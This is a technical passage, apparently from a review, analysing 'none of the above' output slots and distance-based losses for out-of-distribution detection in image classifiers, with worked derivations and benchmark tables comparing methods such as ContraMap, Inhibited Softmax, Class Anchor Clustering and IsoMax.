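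This model is older than deep learning. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, trace the constant background to Bishop's 1994 paper *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, which proposed a numerical test of how novel an input is. Liu and Barbu (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning of GMM with a Uniform Background Component*, use the model for clustering without labels, where the uniform part absorbs outliers that would otherwise distort the clusters. *Robust Factorization Methods Using a Gaussian/Uniform Mixture Model* (2020), which deals with points tracked across images, gives the probability that an observation at distance $x$ from its predicted position is genuine as $1/(1+\sigma^2e^{x^2/2\sigma^2})$. This probability depends on the width $\sigma$ even at $x=0$, where it is 0.8 for $\sigma=0.5$ and 0.2 for $\sigma=2$.

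### The share of outliers is easier to correct than the background

The slot's probability $p_0$ is calibrated if, among inputs given a similar $p_0$, the fraction from outside the classes is close to that value. For example, about 30% of inputs with $p_0$ near 0.3 should come from outside the classes. Calibration depends on both the classifier and the inputs it receives in use.

If $\lambda$ was set for the wrong share of outliers, it is simple to correct. For example, if it was set for 1% and the true share is 10%, the odds of "none" should be 11 times higher for every input, so $\lambda$ should fall by $\log 11\approx2.4$. This raises $p_0$ from 0.30 to 0.83 for one input, but doesn't change how the inputs rank by $p_0$.

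The background density is harder to specify because nobody knows what the outliers will be. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that the true outlier distribution would have to represent every possible class missing from the training data. According to *FLatS* (2023), most distance-based detectors implicitly assume that this distribution is uniform.

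Zhang and Wischik give a small example of how that can fail. The familiar inputs are numbers from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the outliers come from a much narrower Gaussian with the same mean. The outliers all fall where the familiar density is highest, so a detector with a flat background rates them less likely to be outliers than the average familiar input. This can happen with real images too. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) reports an AUROC of 0.095 for a model of the density of CIFAR-10 photographs, so the model ranked outliers as more familiar than the photographs in about nine of ten pairs. Dividing that density by the density under a second "background" model raised the AUROC to 0.931.

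Zhang and Wischik argue that the right test in principle is a threshold on the ratio of the outlier density to the familiar density. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test catches more outliers at the same rate of false alarms. The slot computes this ratio with a constant numerator, so it is the best possible detector for outliers that are uniform in feature space, but it has no such guarantee for other kinds.

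*A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Chen and Linderman, 2025) shows how much the choice of background can matter in feature space. It uses a statistical model that always reserves some probability for an unseen cluster. The log-odds that an input is familiar are again a log-sum-exp score minus a constant, but the background is a broad Gaussian over the whole feature space. The paper tests this against the distance to the nearest centre, which corresponds to a flat background. Both versions use the Mahalanobis distance, a squared distance that accounts for the features' spread and correlation.

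| AUROC (%) | CIFAR-10 near / far | CIFAR-100 near / far | ImageNet-1K near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.4 / 91.8 | 80.3 / 78.9 | 75.8 / 86.3 |
| Nearest centre, flat background | 85.4 / 90.2 | 58.9 / 69.3 | 79.0 / 92.6 |
| Gaussian background | 89.8 / 92.4 | 80.2 / 83.0 | 79.3 / 92.7 |

On CIFAR-100 the flat background did far worse than ordinary softmax confidence, and the Gaussian one recovered about 21 points on near OOD inputs. One reason may be that the overall spread of the familiar features is the spread within classes plus the spread between centres. A hundred centres differ in at most 99 directions, and these networks have 512 features. In the other 413 directions the class distributions and the Gaussian background have the same shape, so they cancel and add no noise to the score. This also means the score can't detect an input that is unusual only in those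 directions. With a thousand classes and 768 features, as in the ImageNet test, there may be no such directions, and the background made almost no difference. But this can't be the whole explanation, because CIFAR-10 has even more directions that cancel and gained much less than CIFAR-100.

### ContraMap, a "none" class for robot maps

*ContraMap* (Le and Zhi, 2026) applies the mixture argument to robot mapping. The input is a point in space, the classes are either "free" and "occupied" or kinds of object, and the extra class stands for places the robot has not observed, such as the space behind a table.

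The method turns each point $x$ into a list of numbers, one for each of many fixed reference points $h_i$. Each number is $e^{-\gamma\|x-h_i\|^2}$, so it is 1 when $x$ is at $h_i$ and shrinks as $x$ moves away. A linear softmax layer then assigns probabilities to the $C$ known classes and the extra class. Here the extra output has learned weights and no constant $\lambda$. To train it, Le and Zhi scatter random points over the map and label them "uncertain".

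Their argument that this output rises with distance from the data goes as follows. A classifier trained well enough on a mixture of real and random points approximates the Bayesian probability that a point is random. If the random points have a constant density $n_0$, and the density of real points is a decreasing function $g$ of the average distance $\bar d(x)$ to the training data, this probability is

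$$p_{C+1}(x)\approx\frac{a_{\text{noise}}\,n_0}{a_{\text{data}}\,g(\bar d(x))+a_{\text{noise}}\,n_0}$$

where $a_{\text{noise}}$ and $a_{\text{data}}$ are the shares of random and real points in training. As $\bar d(x)$ grows, $g$ shrinks and the probability rises or stays level. Other uncertainty measures also rise with distance, for example the variance of a Gaussian process (a standard but slow statistical model), so Le and Zhi conclude that the extra output puts points in roughly the same order as those measures would.

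The assumption about average distance is the weak step. Suppose half of the training points lie at 0 on a line and half at 10. The average distance to them is 5 everywhere between the two groups, so by this measure the empty middle is as familiar as the data. The conclusion is safer if the density itself replaces $g(\bar d(x))$, since the output does rise wherever real points are scarce relative to random ones. The conclusion also holds only where there were random points in training. Far outside the map, as in a radial basis function network, all the logits tend to zero (Le and Zhi's output layer has no added constants), so the probability of "uncertain" tends to only $1/(C+1)$. With two known classes that is one third, whereas the probability of a slot using squared distances in the same space would approach 1.

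Le and Zhi claim that the output orders points by uncertainty, and say that it is not "a calibrated uncertainty estimate in the strict probabilistic sense". The probability depends on the ratio of random points to real ones, which they changed between tasks. For two-dimensional maps they used equal numbers, which amounts to assuming that half of all queries are noise. For scenes of objects on a table, that many random points made the map worse, so they cut the number to 2.5% of the real data and placed the points preferentially near objects. By the formula, the change in ratio alone would turn a probability of 0.5 into 0.024 at the same place. Moving the points toward the objects also breaks the assumption of a constant $n_0$, so the ordering is no longer guaranteed.

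The measured results concern the quality and speed of the maps. On five two-dimensional datasets, ContraMap distinguished occupied from free space with an AUROC between 0.960 and 0.990, always within 0.0013 of the same type of classifier without the extra class. A Bayesian version, which gets its uncertainty from a probability distribution over the weights, was slightly better on one dataset and equal or slightly worse on the others. It took 288 to 790 seconds to train and 65 to 406 seconds to produce a map, while ContraMap took 1.9 to 3.2 seconds to train and less than one second to produce a map.

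Le and Zhi tested the extra class on three-dimensional scenes, measuring the overlap between predicted and true regions (1 is perfect). It raised the overlap from 0.810 to 0.841 on ten outdoor laser scans and from 0.662 to 0.669 on sixty indoor rooms, and increased training time by 10% to 12%. On a hundred tabletop scenes, ContraMap scored 0.485 and a Bayesian method, V-PRISM, scored 0.499, but ContraMap rebuilt a scene in 3.8 seconds, compared with 230 for V-PRISM.

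The additional output adds very little overhead and doesn't make the map worse if the amount of noise is right. Le and Zhi judged the uncertainty only from plots, where it was high in hidden and unobserved areas. They did not count how often points with a given "uncertain" probability were unobserved.

### The slot ranks inputs exactly as the energy score does

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* calls its energy score "non-probabilistic". For a distance-based classifier at a temperature of 1, that score is the soft minimum distance $m$. The slot's probability, $p_0=1/(1+e^{\lambda-m})$, rises strictly with $m$ for any fixed $\lambda$, so both scores put all inputs in the same order and have the same AUROC. They also have the same FPR95, because the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs accepts the same inputs under either score. If only the ordering is trustworthy, then,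 the slot's probability adds nothing to the energy score. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that two scores have the same AUROC for every possible pair of distributions if and only if one is a strictly increasing function of the other.

In an example from the 2020 energy paper, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a familiar photograph a top softmax probability of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. (Energies and $\lambda$ can be negative because the logits of an ordinary layer can be positive.) Adding a slot with $\lambda=-9$ would give the images $p_0$ values of 0.10 and 0.87, while $\lambda=-15$ would give 0.978 and 0.9996. The house number has the higher $p_0$ in both cases, but with $\lambda=-15$ the classifier would reject both images.

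The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, $p_0$ rounds to exactly 1 once $m$ exceeds $\lambda$ by a little more than 17, so all inputs beyond that point tie. It is therefore better to rank inputs by $m$ directly.

The equivalence also does not extend to the highest class probability in a classifier with a slot. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that, for an ideally trained classifier, this probability is $1-p_0$ times the top probability among the known classes, so it mixes unfamiliarity with ambiguity. A familiar stroke halfway between a 1 and a 7, with $p_0=0.02$, has a highest class probability of 0.49. An OOD image with $p_0=0.40$ that resembles only one class has a highest class probability of 0.60, so it would look more familiar than the stroke.

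The two scores must also come from the same logits. Morteza and Li show that if each class is Gaussian, the log-sum-exp of negative half squared distances equals the log density of familiar inputs plus a constant. An ordinary linear layer can produce the same class probabilities without this property, because its logits can omit the $\|z\|^2$ term, which softmax cancels. In their tests on 2021-era networks, computing the energy from distances to the class averages rather than the ordinary logits lowered the FPR95 from 73.6% to 57.0% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the FPR95 rose from 33.0% to 37.2%, although the AUROC improved slightly. The distance to the nearest centre alone did just as well as the log-sum-exp on both datasets.

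The slot helps mostly during training, where its loss constrains the distances themselves and so can change the features and $m$. An energy score computed after training leaves the features unchanged. The slot also comes with a threshold, $\lambda$, while users of the energy score have to pick a cutoff from familiar data. The slot's output is a number between 0 and 1, which is convenient for weighing the harm of a wrong answer against the harm of a rejection, provided it is roughly calibrated.

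### A worked case with 512 features

Modern networks often have hundreds of features, and there the intuition from two-dimensional pictures breaks down. Take $D=512$ independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1 around the class centre, and suppose the other centres are far away, so that $m$ is practically the half squared distance to the input's own centre:

$$d=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{512}(z_i-\mu_i)^2$$

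Each squared deviation averages 1 with a variance of 2, so the sum of all 512 averages 512 with a variance of 1,024. The distance is half this sum, so it averages 256 with a standard deviation of 16. Nearly all familiar inputs have a distance between 208 and 304, within three standard deviations of the average.

With $\lambda=4$, as in the plane, the slot would reject every familiar input. With $\lambda=256$ it rejects about half of them, and with $\lambda=282$ between 5% and 6%. Any such rule inevitably rejects a few familiar inputs. *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) makes this point about its own rule, which also rejects an input when it is too far from all the centres.

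The slot now behaves almost like a switch. Its probability goes from 0.05 to 0.95 while $m$ increases by about 6, which is less than half a standard deviation. With $\lambda=282$, an average familiar input gets a $p_0$ of about $5\times10^{-12}$. Only about 4% of familiar inputs get a value between 0.05 and 0.95, and another 4% get more than 0.95.

A threshold on the slot's output can be useful even if the output is not a meaningful probability. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 inputs are outliers and the slot gives all of them more than 0.95. About 38 of the 990 familiar inputs (4%) also get more than 0.95, so only 21% of the inputs above 0.95 are outliers.

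With ten classes, 1% outliers and a background that fills a box with sides of 10 standard deviations, the Gaussian-plus-uniform formula gives $\lambda\approx711$. An input at a distance of 400, nine standard deviations above the familiar average, would still count as familiar. This is correct if the outliers really are uniform, because a uniform outlier in a box centred on the class lies at an average distance of about 2,130 and practically never comes as close as 400. Outliers in practice can lie much nearer, so this $\lambda$ may classify them all as familiar.

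The formula is also very sensitive to the size of the box. Making the box's sides 10% longer raises $\lambda$ by 49, whereas raising the share of outliers from 1% to 10% changes it by only 2.4. With hundreds of features, probably no one could know the background well enough to calibrate $p_0$ this way.

Errors in the width of a cluster matter just as much. If one class has a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1, its familiar inputs lie at an average distance of 310, and a slot with $\lambda=282$ rejects more than nine in ten of them. Linderman and colleagues found that, in the features of a modern image network, the spread of ImageNet classes differs by more than chance would produce. A class with a larger spread in one feature tended to have a larger spread in most others. Estimating a separate spread for each class is difficult because there is little data per class. When Linderman and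 colleagues estimated all the variances and correlations class by class, near-OOD detection improved by 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 but fell by almost 9 points on ImageNet.

More features can also make outliers harder to detect. Morteza and Li simulated OOD inputs whose average position was 10 standard deviations from every class centre, and more of them went undetected as the number of features rose from 100 to 1,000. The arithmetic above explains why. The displacement adds $10^2/2=50$ to the average distance, whatever the number of features, but the standard deviation of familiar inputs' distances grows from 7 to 22. The increase of 50 therefore falls from seven standard deviations to little more than two.

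An input that lands exactly on a class centre has a distance of 0 and a $p_0$ of about $10^{-122}$, the lowest possible, even though familiar inputs almost never come that close. Zhang and Wischik describe high-dimensional Gaussians as "soap bubbles", with the density highest in the middle but nearly all samples in a thin shell around it. An input at the centre is therefore as atypical as one far outside the shell. The slot doesn't detect it, because $p_0$ only falls as an input approaches a centre. A rule with both a lower and an upper limit on the distance would.

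## Training the centres and the slot on familiar data alone

If a training set contains only familiar inputs, no example is labelled "none of the above". The slot still changes what the network learns, because any probability assigned to it reduces the probability of the correct class and so raises the loss.

### How the slot changes the gradient

For a training example of class $y$, the loss is

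$$L=-\log p_y=d_y+\log\Big(e^{-\lambda}+\sum_k e^{-d_k}\Big)$$

Its derivatives with respect to the distances are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial d_y}=1-p_y,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial d_j}=-p_j\quad (j\ne y)$$

Gradient descent moves against these derivatives, so it pulls the example and its correct centre together with a force of $1-p_y$ and pushes the example and each wrong centre apart with a force of $p_j$. The inward force minus the sum of the outward forces is $1-\sum_k p_k$, which equals $p_0$.

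Without the slot, the class probabilities add up to 1 and the forces sum to zero. The loss then depends only on how near the correct centre is relative to the others, not on its absolute distance. With the slot, a net inward pull of $p_0$ remains.

For squared distances, the direction in which training moves the feature vector shows this even more clearly:

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}=2p_0(\mu_y-z)+2\sum_{j\ne y}p_j(\mu_y-\mu_j)$$

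The sum on the right comes from the competition between classes. It moves the feature vector along the directions from the wrong centres to the correct one, and it depends on the position $z$ only through the probabilities. The slot adds the other term, which points at the correct centre.

In the earlier setup, with centres at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) and $\lambda=4$, a training example of class 1 might lie at (−3, −3). An ordinary softmax already gives class 1 a probability close to 1, so the gradient is practically zero and the example barely moves. With the slot, $p_0$ is above 0.9999 and the loss is about 14, so the example moves toward (0, 0) with nearly full force.

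The pull weakens quickly once the example is inside the circle. For an example on the far side from the other centres, the length of the gradient is about 6 at an unsquared distance of 3 from the centre, 2 at a distance of 2 and 0.09 at a distance of 1. So $\lambda$ sets roughly how tight the clusters have to be, and a network can make them that tight even with many features. In the earlier case with 512 features of standard deviation 1, a slot constant of 4 rejected every familiar input. But a network trained with $\lambda=4$ can shrink its features, and with a standard deviation of 1/16 per feature the average squared distance is only 2.

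If the centres are learned, the same forces act on them in the opposite direction. Each centre moves toward examples of its own class, most strongly toward those with a low $p_y$, and away from examples of other classes that have a noticeable probability of being assigned to it. Without a slot, an example that is far from its centre but correctly classified exerts no force on that centre. This explains how the "pivot points" that Padhy and colleagues observed can persist well away from the middle of their classes.

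The slot constant should not be learned from familiar data. Since $\partial L/\partial\lambda=-p_0$ is always negative, gradient descent would keep increasing $\lambda$, and the slot's probability would gradually shrink toward zero.

### How all the centres can collapse to one point

The simplest distance loss is $d_y$ alone. If the centres are learned, training can reduce this loss to zero by mapping every input to the same feature vector and moving all the centres there too. Every distance is then zero, so the classifier can't tell the classes apart.

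Because the classes compete, placing every example and centre at the same point does not minimise the loss. If all distances are zero, the loss with the slot is $\log(K+e^{-\lambda})$, or about 2.30 for ten classes and $\lambda=4$. If each example sits on its own centre and the other centres are far away, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-\lambda})$, or 0.018. With squared distances, the collapsed state has zero gradient, but it isn't a minimum, since moving the classes slightly apart lowers the loss.

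Fixing the centres in advance, as LeNet-5 did, also prevents the collapse, even with the pure distance loss. Suppose ten centres each lie 10 units from the origin, one along each of ten axes. If the network maps every input to a single point, the best choice is the average of the centres, about 9.5 units from each. The network can reduce that distance only by separating the classes.

Neither remedy keeps unfamiliar inputs away from the centres. The loss has no term for unfamiliar inputs, so a network may still map them close to a centre (feature collapse) without increasing its training loss.

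### Inhibited Softmax, a slot without distances

Możejko, Susik and Karczewski (2018), in *Inhibited Softmax for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks*, added a slot to ordinary logits and trained it on familiar data alone. The formula came from earlier work on aerial photographs, where the extra output stood for the background. With logits $\ell_k$ and a constant $a$, the probability of class $k$ is

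$$\frac{e^{\ell_k}}{e^a+\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}=\frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}\cdot\frac{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}{e^a+\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

The constant $a$ corresponds to $-\lambda$. The first factor on the right-hand side is the ordinary softmax probability. The second, which Możejko and colleagues call the "certainty factor", equals $1-p_0$. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the loss is the ordinary softmax loss plus $-\log(1-p_0)$. Training therefore lowers $p_0$ on every training example, in the hope that it stays higher on inputs unlike them.

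An easy way to lower $p_0$ without learning anything about the data is to raise all the output layer's biases $b_k$ by the same amount. This leaves the softmax loss unchanged but raises the certainty factor, for unfamiliar inputs as much as for familiar ones. With $a=1$ and logits of 2, 1 and 0, raising every bias by 5 lowers the slot's probability from 0.197 to 0.0016. For an input whose logits were all zero, the probability falls from 0.475 to 0.006.

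Like a change of $\lambda$ after training, such a shift doesn't affect how the network ranks its inputs. It does harm during training, because once $p_0$ is near zero everywhere, the net pull is gone and the slot no longer influences the features. Możejko and colleagues therefore removed the biases from the output layer. A distance-based classifier doesn't have this particular problem, because distances can't be negative.

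Even without biases, the logits of a ReLU network can become arbitrarily large far from the training data. To prevent this, Możejko and colleagues replaced the nonlinear function in the last layer before the output with a "kernel" function:

$$f(x)=\frac1{1+x^2}$$

Here $x$ is the weighted sum that a unit receives. The function is 1 at $x=0$, falls to 0.5 at $x=1$ and is only 0.01 at $x=10$, so a unit is active only for a narrow range of sums. If an input falls outside the range of every unit, all the features are near zero, and because there are no biases, so are all the logits. The slot then has the value

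$$p_0=\frac{e^a}{K+e^a}$$

With $a=1$ this is 0.21 for ten classes and 0.003 for a thousand. The slot can exceed this value, since negative weights can make the logits negative, but it can't approach 1 the way a distance-based slot does. With a thousand classes and no active features, the two rejection rules disagree, because the slot is the highest output, 2.7 times the probability of each class, but is far below one half. Setting $a=\log K$ would make the slot one half for any number of classes.

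The argument also has a gap. In the CIFAR-10 network, the last layer before the output has 100 units, each computing a weighted sum of the same 200 numbers. Those 200 numbers can change in at least 100 independent directions without altering any of the sums, so an input that is unusual only in such a direction leaves the features and the slot unchanged.

The remaining addition, the "evidence" term, subtracts $10^{-6}$ times the sum of the features from the loss, so training favours active features on familiar inputs. Without it, familiar inputs might also end up where the units are inactive.

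Możejko and colleagues tested the method on small networks: a version of LeNet-5 for digits, a network with three convolutional layers for CIFAR-10, and a linear classifier for film reviews. They averaged their results over three training runs. The comparison included Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network 50 times with random units switched off, and an ensemble of five networks.

| Familiar / OOD inputs (AUROC) | Softmax confidence | Inhibited Softmax | Without evidence term | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble |
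|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / house numbers (SVHN) | 0.866 | 0.931 | 0.921 | 0.927 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 / faces (LFW-A) | 0.593 | 0.740 | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.755 |
| Digits / printed letters | 0.958 | 0.973 | 0.966 | 0.974 | 0.979 |
| Digits / handwritten letters | 0.956 | 0.978 | 0.964 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Digits / grey CIFAR-10 images | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The slot detected out-of-distribution images about as well as Monte Carlo dropout, with one-fiftieth as many passes through the network. Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 remained without the evidence term. The kernel function seems essential, because ReLU units failed at the task when used in its place. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 84.6%, compared with 85.1% for the ordinary network.

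On CIFAR-10, the slot was slightly worse than softmax confidence (AUROC 0.875) at finding the network's own mistakes. The paper's text gives an AUROC of 0.869 for the slot, but its results table gives 0.85 and lists 0.869 for Monte Carlo dropout. The slot's lower score makes sense because many mistakes are probably ambiguous images, and the overall level of the logits is a poor measure of ambiguity. On film reviews, however, the slot found mistakes with an AUROC of 0.689, while softmax confidence did no better than guessing (0.501).

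The film reviews also show a problem with treating every new dataset as something to reject. The slot distinguished a second collection of film reviews from the training collection with an AUROC of 0.877, compared with 0.837 for softmax confidence. But the classifier labelled 85% of the second collection correctly, close to the 88% it achieved on its own test set. The correct labels for these reviews were still among the known classes, so rejecting the reviews would mostly have discarded correct answers.

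### A separate yes-or-no output for each class

The yes-or-no outputs of Padhy and colleagues have no shared denominator. The probability of class $k$ is $p_k=2/(1+e^{r_k})$, where $r_k=\|z-\mu_k\|$ is the plain distance. Their printed formula has a minus sign in front of the distance. That must be a slip, because the "probability" would then rise from 1 at the centre toward 2 far away, whereas the text describes confidence as highest at the centre.

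The loss for the yes-or-no version adds up one term per class, $-\log p_y-\sum_{j\ne y}\log(1-p_j)$. Differentiating it gives a pull of $1-p_y/2$ on the distance to the correct centre and a push of $1/\sinh r_j$ on the distance to each wrong one. The pull never drops below one half, even at the centre, whereas with a slot it almost vanishes there. Each force depends on only one distance, so the forces can't cancel when all distances grow together. This fits the experiment in which softmax over distances produced pivot points but the yes-or-no version placed its centres close to the middle of the classes.

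The main benefit was better calibration. Padhy and colleagues measured it by sorting predictions into 15 bins of similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. On a task of assigning sentences to 150 kinds of request, the average gap was 0.052 for yes-or-no outputs over distances, 0.079 for ordinary softmax and 0.083 for softmax over distances. The yes-or-no outputs were slightly less accurate than ordinary softmax, at 88.9% against 90.2%. On corrupted photographs, their calibration advantage was largest under the heaviest corruption.

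Detection of OOD images by AUROC was another matter:

| Output layer | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 / SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, ordinary logits | 0.733 | 0.703 | 0.800 | 0.642 |
| Softmax, distances | 0.748 | 0.826 | 0.786 | 0.674 |
| Yes-or-no, ordinary logits | 0.845 | 0.893 | 0.802 | 0.670 |
| Yes-or-no, distances | 0.681 | 0.619 | 0.767 | 0.597 |

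The best-calibrated method was the worst detector on all four pairs, because its scores for misclassified familiar images overlapped with those for OOD images. This overlap would not matter to a user who only wants the accepted answers to be right, since both kinds of input should be rejected. On a mixture of familiar and OOD images, the accepted answers were more accurate with the yes-or-no outputs than with softmax.

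The ordinary softmax baseline in this comparison is weak. Its AUROC of 0.703 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers is well below the 0.85 that Hein and colleagues reported for the same pair, so the 0.826 for softmax over distances may not be a real improvement.

On ImageNet, yes-or-no outputs matched the accuracy of softmax when they used ordinary logits, but not when they used distances. Padhy and colleagues suspect that the learned centres are the cause. Even a batch of 4,096 images has only about four per class, and some classes get fewer by chance, so the gradients for the centres are noisy. The pushes away from the wrong centres may also overwhelm the pull toward the correct one. If a feature vector starts 1 unit from each of a thousand centres, the pull is 0.73, while the 999 pushes add up to about 850. The pull and the pushes balance only when the vector is about 7.6 units from every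 centre, where each class has a probability of 0.001.

### Fixed centres and learned centres

*Class Anchor Clustering* fixes the centres before training. The network produces as many features as there are classes, and each class has its centre 10 units out along its own axis, so all centres are about 14 units apart. With plain distances $r_k$, the loss is

$$\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{r_y-r_j}\Big)+0.1\,r_y$$

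The logarithm is the ordinary softmax loss over negative distances, without a slot. The added term supplies the absolute pull that this loss lacks, with a force of 0.1 on every example at any distance. A slot instead pulls with a force of $p_0$, which is close to 1 far outside the clusters and close to 0 inside them. After training, each centre moves to the average of the correctly classified training examples of its class.

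Each of the five trials randomly splits the classes of one dataset into known and unknown. In the row for vehicles, the known classes are the four kinds of vehicle in CIFAR-10 and the unknown classes are 50 kinds of animal.

| AUROC | Competition only | Pull only | Both, fixed centres | Both, learned centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.957 | 0.979 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| House numbers | 0.833 | 0.888 | 0.942 | 0.946 |
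| CIFAR-10 | 0.739 | 0.751 | 0.803 | 0.791 |
| Vehicles / animals | 0.837 | 0.816 | 0.872 | 0.865 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.717 | 0.749 | 0.772 | 0.764 |

Training with the pull alone would collapse if the centres were learned, but it works tolerably with fixed centres. Combining the pull with competition works better on every dataset, and it beats competition alone by 5 to 11 points on all of them except digits and vehicles. This is the best evidence here that an absolute pull helps detection, although it comes from a constant pull rather than a slot.

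Fixed centres beat learned ones by about one point on photographs and did no better on digits. Results on CIFAR-10 varied by 3 points between random splits, so a one-point difference is weak evidence that fixed centres are better. The comparison is also slightly imperfect, because training with learned centres was unstable until an ordinary softmax loss was added. Fixed centres had clearer practical advantages. Training took about half as many passes through the data, and detection on TinyImageNet declined more slowly as the number of known classes grew from 10 to 50.

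*Class Anchor Clustering* reports an AUROC of 76.0% on TinyImageNet, against 57.7% for softmax confidence, but this gap probably exaggerates how much distances contribute. The softmax figure has no standard deviation and seems to come from earlier publications. In the paper's own experiments, every distance loss reached at least 71%, even the one that did not penalise the absolute distance to the correct centre, so part of the gap may come from better training in general.

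In IsoMax, Macêdo and colleagues start all the class centres at the zero vector and learn them by gradient descent together with the rest of the network. The centres separate because each moves toward its own class's examples and away from those of other classes. Macêdo and colleagues multiply the distances by a constant greater than 1 during training, then drop the constant to flatten the probabilities. They contrast this method with the older "center loss", which adds a pull toward learned centres but keeps the ordinary linear output layer, and with the method of Snell and colleagues, which computes the centres by averaging instead of learning them.

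Macêdo and Ludermir start the centres at random positions instead of at zero in their revised version, IsoMax+, because a zero vector can't be rescaled to a length of 1.

*Distinction Maximization Loss* (Macêdo, Zanchettin and Ludermir, 2022) extends IsoMax+ to a loss called DisMax, which adds the average distance over all centres to each class's distance. DisMax also trains on images made of patches from four random training images, with a target probability of one quarter for each patch's class. The detection score combines the largest logit, the average logit and the entropy. The FPR95 values below are for a 34-layer network (lower is better).

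| Familiar / OOD | Softmax confidence | IsoMax+ | DisMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 (near) | 60.0% | 44.9% | 40.0% |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 55.9% | 17.6% | 8.8% |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 (near) | 80.6% | 82.0% | 78.0% |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 82.9% | 56.4% | 51.5% |

Learned centres made a large difference to detecting images of house numbers, but almost none to detecting near OOD images when the network had a hundred classes to learn. The classifier still accepted about four in five of those near OOD images.

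The average distance in DisMax cancels in the softmax and has no effect on training, so it can't account for most of the improvement over IsoMax+. The patched images must therefore explain the rise in accuracy on CIFAR-100, from 76.5% to 80.6%. One of the paper's experiments supports this, since a small network trained on CIFAR-10 without patched images had the same accuracy under both losses, 95.1%, and nearly the same detection rates when the score was the distance to the nearest centre.

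### Losses with learned centres in 2025 and 2026

*Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives each class several centres and pulls an example only toward the nearest one of its own class, so the other centres can settle on different-looking members of the class. The network represents each input as a bell-shaped distribution in feature space. The pull compares this distribution with a bell-shaped one around the centre, and so controls the width of the clusters as well as their position. Competition comes from a softmax over the distances.

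With several centres per class, a partial form of the old collapse can return. In *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined PALM, a 2024 method, with six centres for each of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. About 9% of the 600 centres were less than about 8 degrees from a centre of another class, so the two practically coincided. The affected classes look alike, such as leopards and tigers, roses and tulips, or buses and trains.

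Peng and colleagues attribute this to giving every class the same number of centres. Their method, APEX, uses a large pre-trained image network to turn the training images into features, then applies a statistical criterion to set the number of clusters for each class. Afterwards, no two centres of different classes coincided by the same standard, although the closest pair was barely outside the limit. The average FPR95 on five far-OOD datasets fell from 33.4% to 30.1%, and a revised distance score lowered it to 29.3%. CIDER, an earlier method with one centre per class, had 47.0%.

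It is less clear that matching centres to classes is responsible. When Peng and colleagues shuffled the chosen numbers among the wrong classes, 18 collisions remained but the FPR95 was still 30.8%. The 0.7-point difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. Near-OOD images also remained difficult, with an FPR95 of 63.3% for the full method and 66.5% for PALM.

Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, tested whether training with centres helps when everything else is equal. They trained the same 18-layer network five times with each loss on each of three datasets. The loss with centres combined a softmax over squared distances with a term that pulls each image's features toward the correct centre. Networks trained with it classified about as accurately as those trained with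 the ordinary softmax loss, but were mostly worse at detecting unfamiliar images. For near-OOD images, their AUROC was lower by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10, 1.0 on CIFAR-100 and 2.8 on ImageNet-200. For far-OOD images, it was 0.3 points higher on CIFAR-10, but 0.6 points lower on CIFAR-100 and 1.4 points lower on ImageNet-200.

These results count against the idea that learning centres automatically produces better features. They are much weaker evidence about a slot, because Genç and colleagues scored inputs by the top softmax probability or the entropy, and with squared distances neither measures how far an input is from all the centres. The absolute pull was also very weak, with a weight of 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and 0.001 on the larger datasets. Genç and colleagues chose these weights for the best accuracy on familiar images, a criterion that does not favour tight clusters. Scoring the same networks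 by the soft minimum distance, and testing a slot trained with the same care, would be more informative.

*VOLTA* (2026) makes the most optimistic claim for learned centres, arguing that they need no additional loss terms. It includes a theorem that the AUROC approaches 1, but the theorem assumes that familiar feature vectors cluster ever more tightly around their centres and that OOD feature vectors stay sufficiently far from all of them, leaving little to prove. To support the second assumption, the paper says that OOD inputs "naturally fall far from all prototypes", but the loss on familiar data has no term that would keep them there.

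## Training the slot on examples of unfamiliar inputs

Auxiliary outliers are training inputs that belong to none of the known classes and are labelled "none of the above". For a classifier of small photographs, they might be several hundred thousand random pictures from the web. Training on them adds a term to the loss that pushes unfamiliar inputs away from the class centres.

In a distance-based classifier, the loss on an outlier is $-\log p_0$, and its derivatives are

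$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial d_k}=-p_k,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial\lambda}=1-p_0$$

Training therefore pushes the outlier away from each centre with a force equal to that class's probability. In the example with three centres and $\lambda=4$, an outlier at (0.5, 0) has $p_0 = 0.023$, so the total force is 0.977, nearly all of it away from centre 1. The force fades once the outlier is well outside the circles.

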